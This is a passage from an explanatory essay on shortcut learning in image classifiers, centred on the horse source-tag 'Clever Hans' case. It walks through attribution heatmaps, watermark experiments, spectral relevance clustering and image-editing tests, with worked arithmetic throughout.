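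They trained 100 networks of a standard design (ResNet-34) from scratch in this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, nearly all the attribution should lie in the region that the alteration could affect. None of the five attribution methods tested came close to this consistently. The best was SHAP, which credits each part of a picture with its average effect when it is added to other parts. When the region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP put 69% of the attribution there, compared with 40% for a random map. A pixel inside the region received 3.3 times as much attribution as a pixel outside it. That could be enough to draw a person's eye to the right place, but almost a third of the attribution lay on pixels that had no information about the label.

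The five methods did not include LRP, and a Fisher vector classifier is very different from a ResNet, so these percentages don't apply to the horse heatmaps. Two of the other findings seem more likely to apply.

The methods often worked better when the clue was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one. Four fifths of the horse pictures have no tag. If a missing tag slightly lowers their horse score, the heatmap could show this only as faint negative relevance in an ordinary-looking corner, which few people would notice.

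Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the alteration was, for instance by changing the font size of the watermark. SHAP did better on larger watermarks, but no other combination of method and alteration showed a consistent trend. People most need help with marks that are hard to see, such as the small print on the horse photographs.

### Whether heat follows the mark or merely its edges

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran a planted-watermark experiment in response to the horse finding and included LRP among the methods they tested. They suspected that attribution methods highlight watermarks because watermarks are conspicuous, whether or not the model has learned anything from them.

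Researchers used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and placed a translucent watermark at the same spot in the upper part of some of them. They built three training sets. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped predict the class. In the balanced set, half of each had it, so it did not help. The last set had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each set, repeating the procedure over five splits of the data and five random starting points.

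The accuracy figures confirm that the networks trained on the confounded set used the watermark. Each figure is the probability, as a percentage, that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded set | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
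| Balanced set | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Set without watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Heatmaps that reveal shortcuts should therefore be much hotter on the watermark for the networks in the top row than for the others. The researchers divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 when the picture had no watermark. When it had one, the ratio was about 2 for all three kinds of network and all five methods they tried, including LRP with the epsilon and alpha-beta rules. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network was trained on the confounded or the balanced set explained 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network at all, gave similar maps.

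The 2% to 3% explained by the training set slightly understates how well the methods distinguish the networks, because half of the test pictures contain no watermark and whether a picture has one dominates the total variation. For LRP with the epsilon rule, watermark presence explains 70% of the variation between confounded and balanced networks, so the training set's 3% is about a tenth of what remains. All five methods gave the confounded networks the higher value, and the gap was visible for the alpha-beta rule. The gap is still a small basis for a diagnosis, and the networks trained without any watermarks assigned them the highest relevance.

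The researchers also reversed the encoding of the pictures, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, and trained the networks again. Accuracy stayed the same. The epsilon rule now assigned the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, while the alpha-beta rule still assigned it more.

The toy neuron shows how that can happen. Its white pixel had a value of 1 and a weight of 3, and its grey pixel had a value of 0.5 and a weight of 2. In the reversed encoding, the white pixel becomes 0 and the grey one stays at 0.5. A neuron with weights of −3 and −2 and a constant of 5 gives the same output for every picture, here again 4. But the white pixel now contributes 0 · (−3) = 0, so its relevance drops from 6 to 0 and the constant absorbs the difference. Lapuschkin and colleagues had encountered the same property in their work on video games, where the black background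 had a value of 0 and would have received no relevance. For the lowest layer, they switched to a rule that depends only on the weights.

These results weaken the idea that heat on a watermark shows a learned shortcut. How far they weaken the horse finding depends partly on what a heatmap should measure. Clark and colleagues hold that a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the label. LRP divides up the score for one picture, and a mark can change that score without being associated with the label. This seems to have happened in their own tests, where the accuracy of networks trained without watermarks fell from 89.8 to 84.7 when watermarks appeared on the test pictures. The heat on the watermark may have correctly shown what changed those scores, but it would still mislead someone looking for a shortcut, so their objection is still a valid warning about how people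 use heatmaps.

The researchers also took absolute values before measuring, which discarded the sign of the relevance, so a watermark that counted for "dog" would look the same as one that counted against it. The Fisher vector heatmaps for aeroplanes show how much the sign can matter. Lapuschkin and colleagues found positive relevance on plain sky at the top of the picture and negative relevance where a tree, or part of the aeroplane itself, blocked the view of the sky. An edge detector would mark the tree and leave the sky blank, so at least for this class, the heatmaps did not simply follow conspicuous structure.

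The Fisher vector classifier should also produce the same heatmaps if it is retrained on pictures with light and dark reversed. The last step in tracing its relevance back to the pixels ignores their values, and the reversal only rotates each edge's direction by 180 degrees, which moves the entries of an edge histogram to other positions.

In networks that had learned nothing useful from the watermark, its conspicuousness alone roughly doubled the importance of the area it covered. By comparison, almost all the relevance in the published horse photograph lay in the bottom left corner. If that corner is a sixteenth of the picture and holds 80% of the relevance, its pixels have nearly 13 times the average relevance. The comparison is rough because the models and relevance rules differ, and the ratio for the whole class suggests that most tagged pictures were less extreme.

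Clark and colleagues describe the original case as two observations, that a heatmap highlighted the watermark and that the watermark was specific to one class. (They also describe the task as telling horses from cars, although the classifier scored 20 classes separately.) Their account leaves out the experiments in which the original team cut the tag from one picture and pasted it into another. Those experiments altered the pictures and recorded the score, so they don't depend on the heatmap being right.

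### Whether the top of the network still counts

Rules that pass on only positive shares, such as the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, can also produce heatmaps that look informative but depend on little of the classifier.

Suppose every layer of a network has two neurons, A and B, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron with the same letter in the layer below and 40% to the other. If A starts with all the relevance, the split between A and B is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. If B starts with all of it, the split after three layers is 49.6 to 50.4, so opposite starting points would produce almost identical heatmaps. A real network has far more neurons and uneven shares, so the speed of this blurring depends on its weights, but repeated averaging still tends to even out the differences. The final map would then depend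 mainly on the early layers, which respond to edges, and hardly at all on the class being explained.

Lapuschkin and colleagues set $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ for their network, which means that it also passes on negative shares. A neuron with one supporting and one opposing input passes 200% of its relevance to the first and −100% to the second, so differences can grow as well as shrink on the way down. The arithmetic therefore doesn't settle whether their network heatmaps had this problem. A direct check, which Zhou and colleagues credit to a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, is to randomise the model's weights, or the labels it learns from, and see whether the heatmap changes. The Fisher vector classifier is less exposed because relevance is passed down only twice after the step in which the class weights enter. Replacing the horse weights with the boat weights changes the relevance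 of nearly every number before any of it reaches a patch.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before relying on it, by training a model that is certain to use a known feature and checking whether the method finds it. For the horse classifier, this would mean randomising the horse labels in the PASCAL pictures, printing a new notice in the corner of those labelled positive, and retraining the classifier. A second version, with the notice on equal numbers of positive and negative pictures, would supply the control that Clark and colleagues used. Any heat on the notice in that version would come only from the print being conspicuous. Subtracting it from the heat in the first version would give a fair estimate of how much heat is due to a learned cue.

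## How clustering heatmaps reveals marks across a whole class

A fifth of the pictures in the horse class have the tag, so anyone who opens ten random heatmaps from that class has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. For a mark on 2% of a class, a person would have to open about 149 heatmaps for a 95% chance of seeing it. They would then have to guess whether the classifier regularly relied on the mark or had done so only in that one picture.

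Lapuschkin and colleagues designed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort all the heatmaps of a class into groups of similar ones, so that a person only has to inspect a few examples from each group.

### From heatmaps to a graph

The researchers ran SpRAy separately on the test pictures of each PASCAL class. They used LRP to compute a heatmap for every picture, laid a 20 by 20 grid over it and added up the relevance in each cell, which gave 400 numbers per picture whatever its shape. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave qualitatively the same results.

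They then linked each heatmap to its $k$ nearest heatmaps, with $k=\log(n)$ for a class of $n$ pictures. For 300 pictures the natural logarithm is 5.7, so $k$ is five or six. Two heatmaps are linked if either is among the other's $k$ nearest. Every link has the same weight, and weighting links by distance made little difference.

Because $k$ is so small, a group of very similar heatmaps can end up linked only to each other. The graph then splits, or nearly splits, into separate pieces, which the rest of the method finds.

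*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a 2020 review, gives a general procedure that works with any method of explaining single predictions, not only LRP. The steps are to explain the prediction for each picture, scale the explanations to a common size and cluster them.

### Why separate groups give zero eigenvalues

Suppose a class has six heatmaps. A, B and C are hot at the bottom left, while D, E and F are hot in the middle. The logarithm of 6 is 1.8, so each heatmap gets two links, and the graph consists of two separate triangles. The graph Laplacian $L$ is a table with one row per heatmap. It has the heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two heatmaps share a link:

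$$L=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1&0&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0&0&0\\-1&-1&2&0&0&0\\0&0&0&2&-1&-1\\0&0&0&-1&2&-1\\0&0&0&-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

A number $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $L$ if $Lv=\lambda v$ for some list $v$ that gives each heatmap a number, not all zero. The entry of $Lv$ for heatmap A is $2v_A-v_B-v_C=(v_A-v_B)+(v_A-v_C)$, the sum of the differences between A's number and the numbers of the two heatmaps linked to it, B and C.

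If A, B and C get the number 1 and the others get 0, no link joins two different numbers, so every row returns 0 and $\lambda=0$ is an eigenvalue. The same is true if D, E and F get the 1s instead. Each separate piece of a graph gives one such list, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces.

Groups of real heatmaps rarely separate this cleanly. If C and D also share a link, the list 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 no longer gives all zeros, because C and D have different values in it, and only one zero eigenvalue remains. But the next eigenvalue is still small, because only one of the seven links crosses between the groups.

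| Graph of six heatmaps | Eigenvalues of $L$ | Eigenvalues of the normalised version |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Two triangles joined by one link | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5, 1.63 |
| Every heatmap linked to every other | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 |

The jump from small eigenvalues to larger ones is the eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before it suggests the number of groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the normalised Laplacian, $L_{\text{sym}}=D^{-1/2}LD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is the diagonal part of $L$. The normalisation corrects for the number of links, which let them compare classes of different sizes.

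The lists, called eigenvectors, show which heatmap belongs to which group. For the joined triangles, the eigenvector for 0.44 is 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1. The positive numbers mark one triangle and the negative numbers mark the other, so any ordinary clustering method can separate them.

### The four groups of horse pictures

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps jumped after the third and again after the fourth. The researchers inspected four groups. The heat lay on the horse and rider in one group, and on wooden hurdles and other things found at riding tournaments in another. In the remaining two, it lay on the source tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. The two tag groups were well separated from everything else, while the hurdle pictures were part of the main cloud, which may explain the two jumps.

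The same procedure found no such groups in the raw photographs or in the neural network's heatmaps. In both cases the largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first, which indicates a single connected group. The procedure arranged the photographs by colour and scene layout, and the network's heatmaps by whether the horse and rider dominated or other features counted against "horse".

The tag in the earlier worked example covers 1% of the picture, so it hardly affects a comparison of photographs, but it can hold most of the relevance in a heatmap. Clustering the heatmaps therefore groups the pictures by how this classifier scored them.

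However, the horse images tested SpRAy on a known case, because the team had already found the tag by eye in 2016. The first new discovery the team made with SpRAy was that the neural network used padded borders as evidence for aeroplanes. They had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes.

They also ranked the classes by their second eigenvalue, which is low when a class nearly splits in two. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses had the lowest value and boats the second lowest, with cars noticeably higher. Horses ranked only fourth for the raw photographs and sixth for the network. This ranking was a better guide to which classes to inspect than the outside-inside relevance ratio.

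A low second eigenvalue is still only a hint that the heatmaps form groups. Six heatmaps linked in a chain, each to the next, have eigenvalues of 0, 0.27, 1, 2, 3 and 3.73. The second is lower than the 0.44 of the joined triangles, although a chain has no groups. The chain's eigenvalues rise steadily, without the one large jump that would suggest groups.

### Why one tag made two groups

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it groups those with heat in the same places. The example tag is 144 pixels wide, so it spans 6 of the 20 columns in a landscape picture 480 pixels wide, but 8 in a portrait picture 360 pixels wide. The two heatmaps are similar, but each has closer matches among pictures of its own orientation. Each heatmap has only five or six links, and those closer matches can take all of them.

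A person looking at the two groups sees the same tag in both and merges them. The clustering has no information about what is printed in the corner, so it could also put pictures with heat on a tag in the same group as pictures with heat on a tuft of grass in that corner.

Clustering has more trouble with a mark that moves from picture to picture. Suppose each heatmap's relevance adds up to 1, and a tag spreads it evenly over 6 cells. If the tag covers 6 entirely different cells in another picture, the squared distance between the two heatmaps is 6 · (1/6)² + 6 · (1/6)² = 0.33. An ordinary horse heatmap might spread its relevance evenly over 100 other cells, which puts it at a squared distance of 6 · (1/6)² + 100 · (1/100)² = 0.18 from either tagged heatmap. The two tagged heatmaps are therefore further from each other than from the ordinary one. If a watermark never appears in the same place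 twice, its pictures will tend to be grouped with the ordinary ones, however strongly the classifier relies on it.

SpRAy can also miss a cue that most of a class shares, because there is no contrasting group. This may have happened with the Fisher vector classifier, which relied on plain sky to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers noticed this reliance when they looked closely at a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps, but it was less apparent in the eigenvalues.

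### Ranking a thousand classes

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 classes of the usual ImageNet benchmark. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) automated this step in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They took the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and used each heatmap's entries in them as its coordinates. They then clustered the heatmaps in this space, called the spectral embedding, where the groups are already separated, and scored how well the clusters separated.

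The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them:

$$S^{(b)}=\sum_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top,\qquad S^{(w)}=\sum_k\sum_{x\in c_k}(x-\mu_k)(x-\mu_k)^\top$$

Here $x$ is a heatmap's position in the embedding, $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $c_k$ and $\mu$ is the centre of all the heatmaps. With a single coordinate, the between-cluster and within-cluster spreads are both sums of squares. The joined triangles have cluster centres at 0.85 and −0.85, a between-cluster spread of 1.46 and a within-cluster spread of 0.26, so the ratio is 5.7. The chain, cut in the middle, has spreads of 0.83 and 0.51, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio therefore distinguishes the two graphs, which the second eigenvalue alone did not. The full method uses several coordinates and averages the score over several clusterings to get one number per class,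 $\tau$.

The researchers first tested $\tau$ on a planted cue. They made ten versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each version they coloured 20% of the examples of one digit and left the rest white, then trained a network. To check whether the network had learned the colour, they coloured every validation picture and measured how far accuracy fell below its usual 98–99%.

The score was high for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For all of these except 1, accuracy on the coloured pictures fell below 30%, so those networks had clearly relied on colour. The network for 1 was much less affected, despite its high score. The network for 8 often misclassified coloured digits as an 8, yet its score was close to 0. Even in a simple test with one obvious cue, a low score therefore does not rule out that a network relies on that cue.

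The team scored and ranked all 1,000 ImageNet classes for VGG16, a standard neural network. "Laptop" stood out because it contained a large cluster of nearly identical pictures. They then inspected the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest-ranked and 63 random ones, and judged whether each contained a suspicious feature. Among the top 20, the score was a good predictor of whether a class contained such a feature. In the other two sets it was almost useless, and even some of the lowest-ranked classes contained suspicious features. The team judged only what the pictures contained, so these results cannot confirm that the network used each feature.

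### Why a search for odd pictures is not enough

Tran and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler method, Spectral Signatures, to find pictures that an attacker has tampered with. It needs no heatmaps and uses a network's activations, the numbers that its units produce for each picture. For all pictures with one label, it finds the direction in which the activations vary most and flags as suspect the pictures furthest from the average along that direction.

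Anders and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels as the mark. In one version they put the patch on 25% of the aeroplane pictures, as with the horse tag. In the other they put it on 10% of all pictures and relabelled those pictures "aeroplane", which is a backdoor attack. They measured success by the probability that a marked picture gets a higher suspicion score than an unmarked one. It was 1.0 for the backdoor and barely above 0.5, the level of guessing, for the patch on real aeroplanes.

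The backdoor was easy to find because most of the marked pictures didn't show what their label named. CIFAR-10's classes are equally large, so if the patches were spread evenly, about 47% of the pictures labelled "aeroplane" actually showed cats, ships and other classes. A patch on a real aeroplane leaves the picture otherwise typical of its class. The horse tag was like this, since the tagged pictures did show horses.

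The experiment does not show that SpRAy would have succeeded where Spectral Signatures failed, because the SpRAy test with planted colours used different pictures and a different network. The CIFAR-10 networks were also weak, with accuracies of 49.1% and 46.6% on clean pictures. It is unclear from those figures whether the first network relied on the patch. If it ignored the patch, there would have been little for any method to find.

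### Clustering relevance inside the network

SpRAy can also cluster the relevance that LRP assigns to a network's internal units. Deeper layers tend to respond to more complex features and depend less on exactly where those features appear. Delzer and Bender (2026) also point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that cues that overlap in the picture, such as a background texture and a colour cast, are hard to tell apart in a heatmap, but different internal units may respond to them.

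Anders and colleagues compared how well heatmap clusters separated at different layers of VGG16 for three classes. For "laptop", the clusters separated best at the input pixels, where the leading cluster showed the same computer-drawn laptop from the same angle, with different patterns on its lid. "Mountain bike" clusters also separated best there, because of a grey border with a watermark. "Swimming trunks" clusters separated best at an intermediate layer. The researchers suggest that more complex features separate best at deeper layers, although three classes are weak evidence for a trend.

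Leaving out one cluster at a time and recomputing the score showed which clusters mattered most. For "swimming trunks", the two clusters with the greatest effect contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The first questionable cue, men's bare upper bodies, appeared in the cluster with the third-greatest effect out of 32. Automatically removing the most distinct cluster would have discarded good evidence.

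### What a person still has to do

Somebody therefore has to look at each cluster, work out what its pictures have in common and decide whether the classifier should use that feature. Preparing the heatmaps also requires judgement. In the MNIST test, the researchers were looking for a colour cue, so they kept the relevance of the colour channels separate, although people often add them together for display.

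*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, a 2025 study, applied SpRAy to brain scans, choosing groups by the eigengap and averaging the heatmaps in each. Clustering is easier with brain scans than with horse photographs because SpRAy compares locations in the images, and heads look much more alike from one scan to the next.

Once a person has confirmed a few marked pictures, software can help find the rest. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) use the confirmed pictures to estimate a "concept direction" in the network's internal activations that is associated with the mark. They rank all the other pictures along this direction, have a person check those at the top, and estimate the direction again from the corrected labels. They use each internal feature's strongest response anywhere in the picture, so a mark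 can score highly wherever it appears. This helps find marks that clustering heatmaps by position can miss, but only after somebody has found the first examples.

Very rare marks may never reach that stage. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort pictures into those with and without a misleading cue, and found that it struggled when the cue was complex or one of the groups was very small. The number of links may be part of the reason. In a class of 300 pictures with six links each, if only five pictures carry a mark, each can link to only four others like it, so at least two of its links must go to unmarked pictures. A mark must appear in at least seven pictures before they can separate completely from the rest, even if their heatmaps are identical.

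## Cutting the tag out of horse pictures and pasting it into others

The heatmaps and their clusters suggested that the classifier used the source tag as a cue. To test this directly, Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from horse photographs and added it to a picture of a car.

### The edited photographs

In 2016, Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from one horse photograph and wrote that the Fisher vector classifier's prediction quality "will be considerably reduced" without it. They stated this as an expectation and gave no score for the edited picture.

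In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse with the tag in place and missed it once the tag was gone, while the network's prediction and heatmap stayed the same. In another example, the Fisher vector classifier again recognised a tagged horse and failed on the edited version.

For the opposite test, Lapuschkin and colleagues placed a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier correctly found no horse, but it detected one when they added the tag. In the main text of their 2019 article, they call the car a Ferrari and describe the result as a switch from "car" to "horse".

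That description goes a little further than the appendix, which covers only the horse detector. Each class has its own detector, so a picture can pass several at once. The answer switches from "car" to "horse" only if the horse score overtakes the car score or the car score drops below zero. The tag may have lowered the car score a little, because the classifier scales its list of numbers to a fixed length, so adding anything to a picture shrinks the other numbers. If the tag's numbers had a combined length of 0.3 and the rest of the picture's had a length of 1, the total length would be √(1 + 0.09) ≈ 1.04, and scaling would shrink the other numbers by about 4%. That is too little to make the classifier miss an obvious car, so the rise in the horse score probably matters more.

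Colour scaling could explain why the Fisher vector heatmap changed completely in the 2016 account but only in the corner in the 2019 one. Many programs scale a heatmap's colours to its strongest pixel. If the strongest pixel on the tag has a relevance of 10 and the strongest on the horse has 1, the horse appears at a tenth of full colour. Without the tag, the same value of 1 gets full colour, so the heatmap looks entirely different even though the relevance outside the corner has not changed.

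If the 2019 description is right, the rest of the picture, including the horse, gave the classifier the same evidence with or without the tag. That evidence alone was too weak for it to detect a horse.

The published edits are two removals and one insertion, and the text gives the outcomes only as "horse" or "no horse", without the size of the change. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that, in the extreme case, an explanation of a single test picture can expose a classifier's focus on the tag. One picture can show that the classifier is able to depend on the tag, but not how often it does.

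### Recall with and without the tag

The researchers therefore also compared whole groups of pictures, using a design from a study of object recognition in people, macaque monkeys and neural networks. For each property that might make a horse easier to recognise, they sorted the horse test pictures into groups and measured each classifier's recall within each group.

They measured the picture's average brightness, the share of it that the boxes around the horses covered, and the angle of each box's diagonal, which roughly indicates pose. A square box has an angle of 45 degrees, and a tall, narrow one is closer to 90. Both classifiers did better on horses of a reasonable size and on upright boxes.

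They then added the two features that clustering had found, the tag and the hurdle. Only the Fisher vector classifier did much better on the tagged pictures.

The network serves as a rough control. If the tagged pictures were just better photographs, with sharp, well-lit horses in the middle, the network should also have detected more horses in them. The control is imperfect because pictures from one site could share something that helps only a patch-based classifier, such as the same grass or arena sand.

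Such a comparison can be misleading. The network also had higher recall on pictures with hurdles, but the shape of the bounding box may explain this. Many of those pictures show a horse from the front in mid-jump, which gives a tall, narrow box, and the network found every horse in the group with the tallest boxes.

Suppose the network finds all horses in this pose and 80% of the others, with or without hurdles. If 60% of hurdle pictures and 10% of the rest show the pose, its recall is 0.6 · 100 + 0.4 · 80 = 92% with hurdles and 0.1 · 100 + 0.9 · 80 = 82% without. The ten-point gap comes entirely from the pose, and it disappears when pictures with and without hurdles are compared separately for each pose.

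The researchers used heatmaps to tell whether the network relied on the hurdle or the pose. Erasing the hurdles from some pictures would have tested this more directly, without depending on the heatmaps being right.

The tag comparison could in principle have the same problem, because it measures recall on every horse in the test set without holding the rest of the picture constant. The edited photographs help because only the tag changes in them, although there are very few. The two methods agree for the Fisher vector classifier, so it is hard to see what other than the tag could explain the results.

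The case that the network ignored the tag is weaker, because cropping may sometimes have removed the tag from its input. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) argues that networks are unlikely to learn from the domain name or timestamp often found in the bottom right corner of ImageNet's "carton" images, because the usual centre crop cuts it off. The PASCAL network's heatmaps came from a central square too, but its published test scores also used the four corner squares, which could contain the tag.

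### Whether the tag was needed, and whether it was enough

Erasing the tag tests whether the classifier needed it, and pasting it in tests whether it is enough to produce the answer "horse". Both results apply only to the picture in question, because the classifier detects a horse when the score is above zero, and the outcome depends on how close the score was to zero before the edit. Suppose that the tag adds 0.5 to the horse score of every picture:

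| Picture | Score without tag | Score with tag | Does the tag change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in an open field | 0.4 | 0.9 | No |
| Horse half hidden by a fence | −0.2 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Car on a meadow | −0.3 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Car in a street | −0.9 | −0.4 | No |

The tag has the same effect in all four pictures, but it changes the classifier's answer only in the middle two rows. Testing only those rows would overstate the tag's effect, and testing only the outer two could make it seem to have none.

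The meadow may therefore have mattered. Grass is common in horse pictures, and in the 2016 heatmaps it counted in favour of "sheep", so it may also have raised the car's horse score towards zero. The experiment shows that adding a tag to a car in a meadow was enough to make the classifier label it a horse. A car in a street or a sofa in a living room would be a harder test.

The average change in score over many pictures would be much more informative. The researchers could have pasted the tag into every test picture without a horse, then reported the average rise in the horse score and the share of pictures whose score crossed zero. This would have been feasible, since the same team altered thousands of pictures to test the padded borders.

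There are also three ways in which an edited picture can mislead.

The horse score may also have dropped because the edit itself leaves a trace. Filling the tag's strip with a flat colour creates a smooth rectangle with a sharp outline, and copying grass from nearby creates a repeated texture. The Fisher vector classifier measures edges, so either could lower the horse score even if the tag had never mattered. The 2019 account makes this explanation somewhat less likely, since it mentions only that the heat on the tag vanished, not that new evidence against "horse" appeared in its place. A proper control would make the same edit in the bottom right corner, or in the bottom left corner of horse pictures that never had a tag.

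The car picture partly controls for the effects of editing. The researchers pasted the car onto the meadow in both the tagged and untagged versions, so the seams around the car can't explain the difference between them. But pasting in the tag could also have added a background or a rough edge. Adding a blank strip of the same size would test for that.

Edited pictures can also be unlike anything in the training data. This hardly affects the removals, because four fifths of the horse photographs have no tag anyway. If the classifier misses a horse whose tag was removed, it is making the kind of mistake it would make on ordinary photographs. But as far as anyone has reported, no training picture showed a car with the horse site's tag, so the classifier never had to learn that the tag can appear without a horse. Pasting the tag onto a car therefore shows how heavily the classifier weighs the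 tag, but gives little indication of how often it would mistake cars for horses in practice.

Editing separates the tag from the style of the site's photographs, which the recall comparison could not do. But the tag's own features are still correlated, because erasing the tag removes its letters, their strokes, their contrast with the background and their place in the corner all at once, and pasting it in adds them all at once.

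### The controls that were missing

Both results fit all three interpretations of the corner, and the classifier's design rules out only a response to source tags in general. The researchers would have had to alter the tag, not just add or remove it, to find out whether the lettering affects the classification anywhere in the picture or only at the bottom left.

They did not report trying another site's tag, scrambled letters, another corner or another size. Each of these tests would need a measure finer than "horse" or "no horse". One option is the share of the original effect that survives the change:

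$$\rho=\frac{f(x_{\text{altered}})-f(x_{\text{none}})}{f(x_{\text{original}})-f(x_{\text{none}})}$$

Here $f$ is the horse score, and the three versions of the picture $x$ have an altered tag, no tag and the original tag. If the scores are −0.1 with the tag moved to the top right corner, −0.4 with no tag and 0.2 with the original tag, then $\rho=0.3/0.6$, so 50% of the tag's effect survives the move. A yes-or-no test would suggest that the tag works only at the bottom left, because the classifier finds no horse in the picture with the moved tag.

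If scrambled letters or another site's tag gave a high $\rho$, the classifier might be responding to almost any fine, high-contrast detail. Pasting in a strip of wire fence with the same size and contrast would help to test this. If the fence had most of the original tag's effect, "source tag" would be a poor name for the cue.

The original pictures could provide some evidence about the effect of the tag's position without any editing. The researchers found the tags at the bottom or bottom left of the horse pictures, so their position varied somewhat. Somebody could group the tagged pictures by the tag's position and compare how much the tag adds in each group. This comparison would have the same confounds as the hurdles, but the pictures would be real photographs without editing traces.

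### Later experiments on the horse photographs

Other researchers have looked for the same reliance on source tags in neural networks. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues trained an anomaly detector, a network that separates unusual pictures from normal ones. They used ImageNet photographs as the normal pictures and PASCAL horse pictures as the anomalies, so a detector working as intended would highlight the horses.

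Their network turns a picture into a coarse grid of outputs, each of which depends on a limited region of the picture. A cell with output $\phi$ has an anomaly value of $\sqrt{\phi^2+1}-1$. If $a$ is the average anomaly value over all the cells, the training penalty is $a$ for a normal picture and $-\log(1-e^{-a})$ for a horse picture. The penalty for a horse picture is 2.35 when $a$ is 0.1 but only 0.15 when $a$ is 2.

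The penalty depends only on the average, not on which cells raise it. If a tag covers 4% of the cells and those cells average 50, the overall average reaches 2 even if every other cell is zero. Training can therefore succeed on a tagged picture without the network responding to the horse at all.

In the tagged examples, the heatmaps had high values on the watermark in the lower left corner and low values elsewhere. In other pictures, bars, grids and fences had high values, which Liznerski and colleagues attribute to the many photographs of horses jumping over bars or standing in fenced areas.

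The grid's values add up to the anomaly score, so these heatmaps don't depend on a separate attribution method. The network applies the same weights at every position, so its response to the tag should be much the same in any corner, apart from effects near the picture's border. That makes it more likely, at least for this network, that it learned a pattern that works anywhere than one tied to the bottom left. But lettering and fences both consist of closely spaced strokes, and the heatmaps can't show whether the network learned the two separately or learned one edge pattern that covers both. The researchers didn't try removing or inserting the tag.

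*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports the same kind of behaviour in a VGG16 network trained on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. Training scaled each picture's shorter side to 224 pixels and cropped only the longer side at random, so every landscape picture kept its bottom edge. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) adds a measure of certainty. A Bayesian network has a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, which gives a range of heatmaps for each picture. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark with high certainty in one horse photograph and the rider in another.

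These results bear on why the network of Lapuschkin and colleagues did not seem to use the tag. If networks can learn the tag from the 2007 photographs, a deep design does not by itself prevent this, and the different training pictures or crops used for that network become a more likely explanation. But the evidence is again a few heatmaps, and Clark and colleagues found that a conspicuous watermark attracts heat even in networks that learned nothing useful from it. High certainty does not rule this out, because a watermark that is easy to see could attract heat under every plausible set of weights.

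*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) goes further by trying to correct the reliance on tags. Without feedback, the classifier learned to use the source tag in the bottom left corner of the horse pictures. After the researchers retrained it with feedback from a user on where the tag was, its explanations no longer highlighted the tag. The pasting test would be useful here too, as for the original classifier. If pasting the tag into a car picture raised the horse score before the retraining but not afterwards, that would be better evidence of a repair than the change in the explanations.

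None of these experiments returned to the Fisher vector classifier. Training it on the 2007 photographs with all the tags erased would show how much of its average precision on horses depended on the tag. The share of tagged pictures limits how large the effect could be. Suppose a fifth of the horse pictures are tagged, and the classifier finds 95% of those and 70% of the others. Its recall is 0.2 · 95 + 0.8 · 70 = 75%. If it found only 70% of the tagged pictures once their tags were erased, its recall would fall by 5 points. If it found none of them, its recall would fall by 19.

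Average precision is a different measure, so this gives only a rough idea of the scale. But a loss of 5 points would leave most of the classifier's oddly good result on horses unexplained. The hurdles and riders in the untagged pictures may well have raised the horse score more than the tag did.

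## Padded image borders as evidence for aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their neural network counted strips of filler above and below a photograph as evidence for an aeroplane. They replaced the filler in several ways to see which of its properties mattered, whereas for the horse tag they tried only two conditions, with and without the tag.

### Where the strips came from

The network accepts only square images, and most photographs are not square. The researchers shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the rest of the square by repeating the outermost pixels, a common practice in computer vision. They then cropped a 227-by-227-pixel square and gave it to the network.

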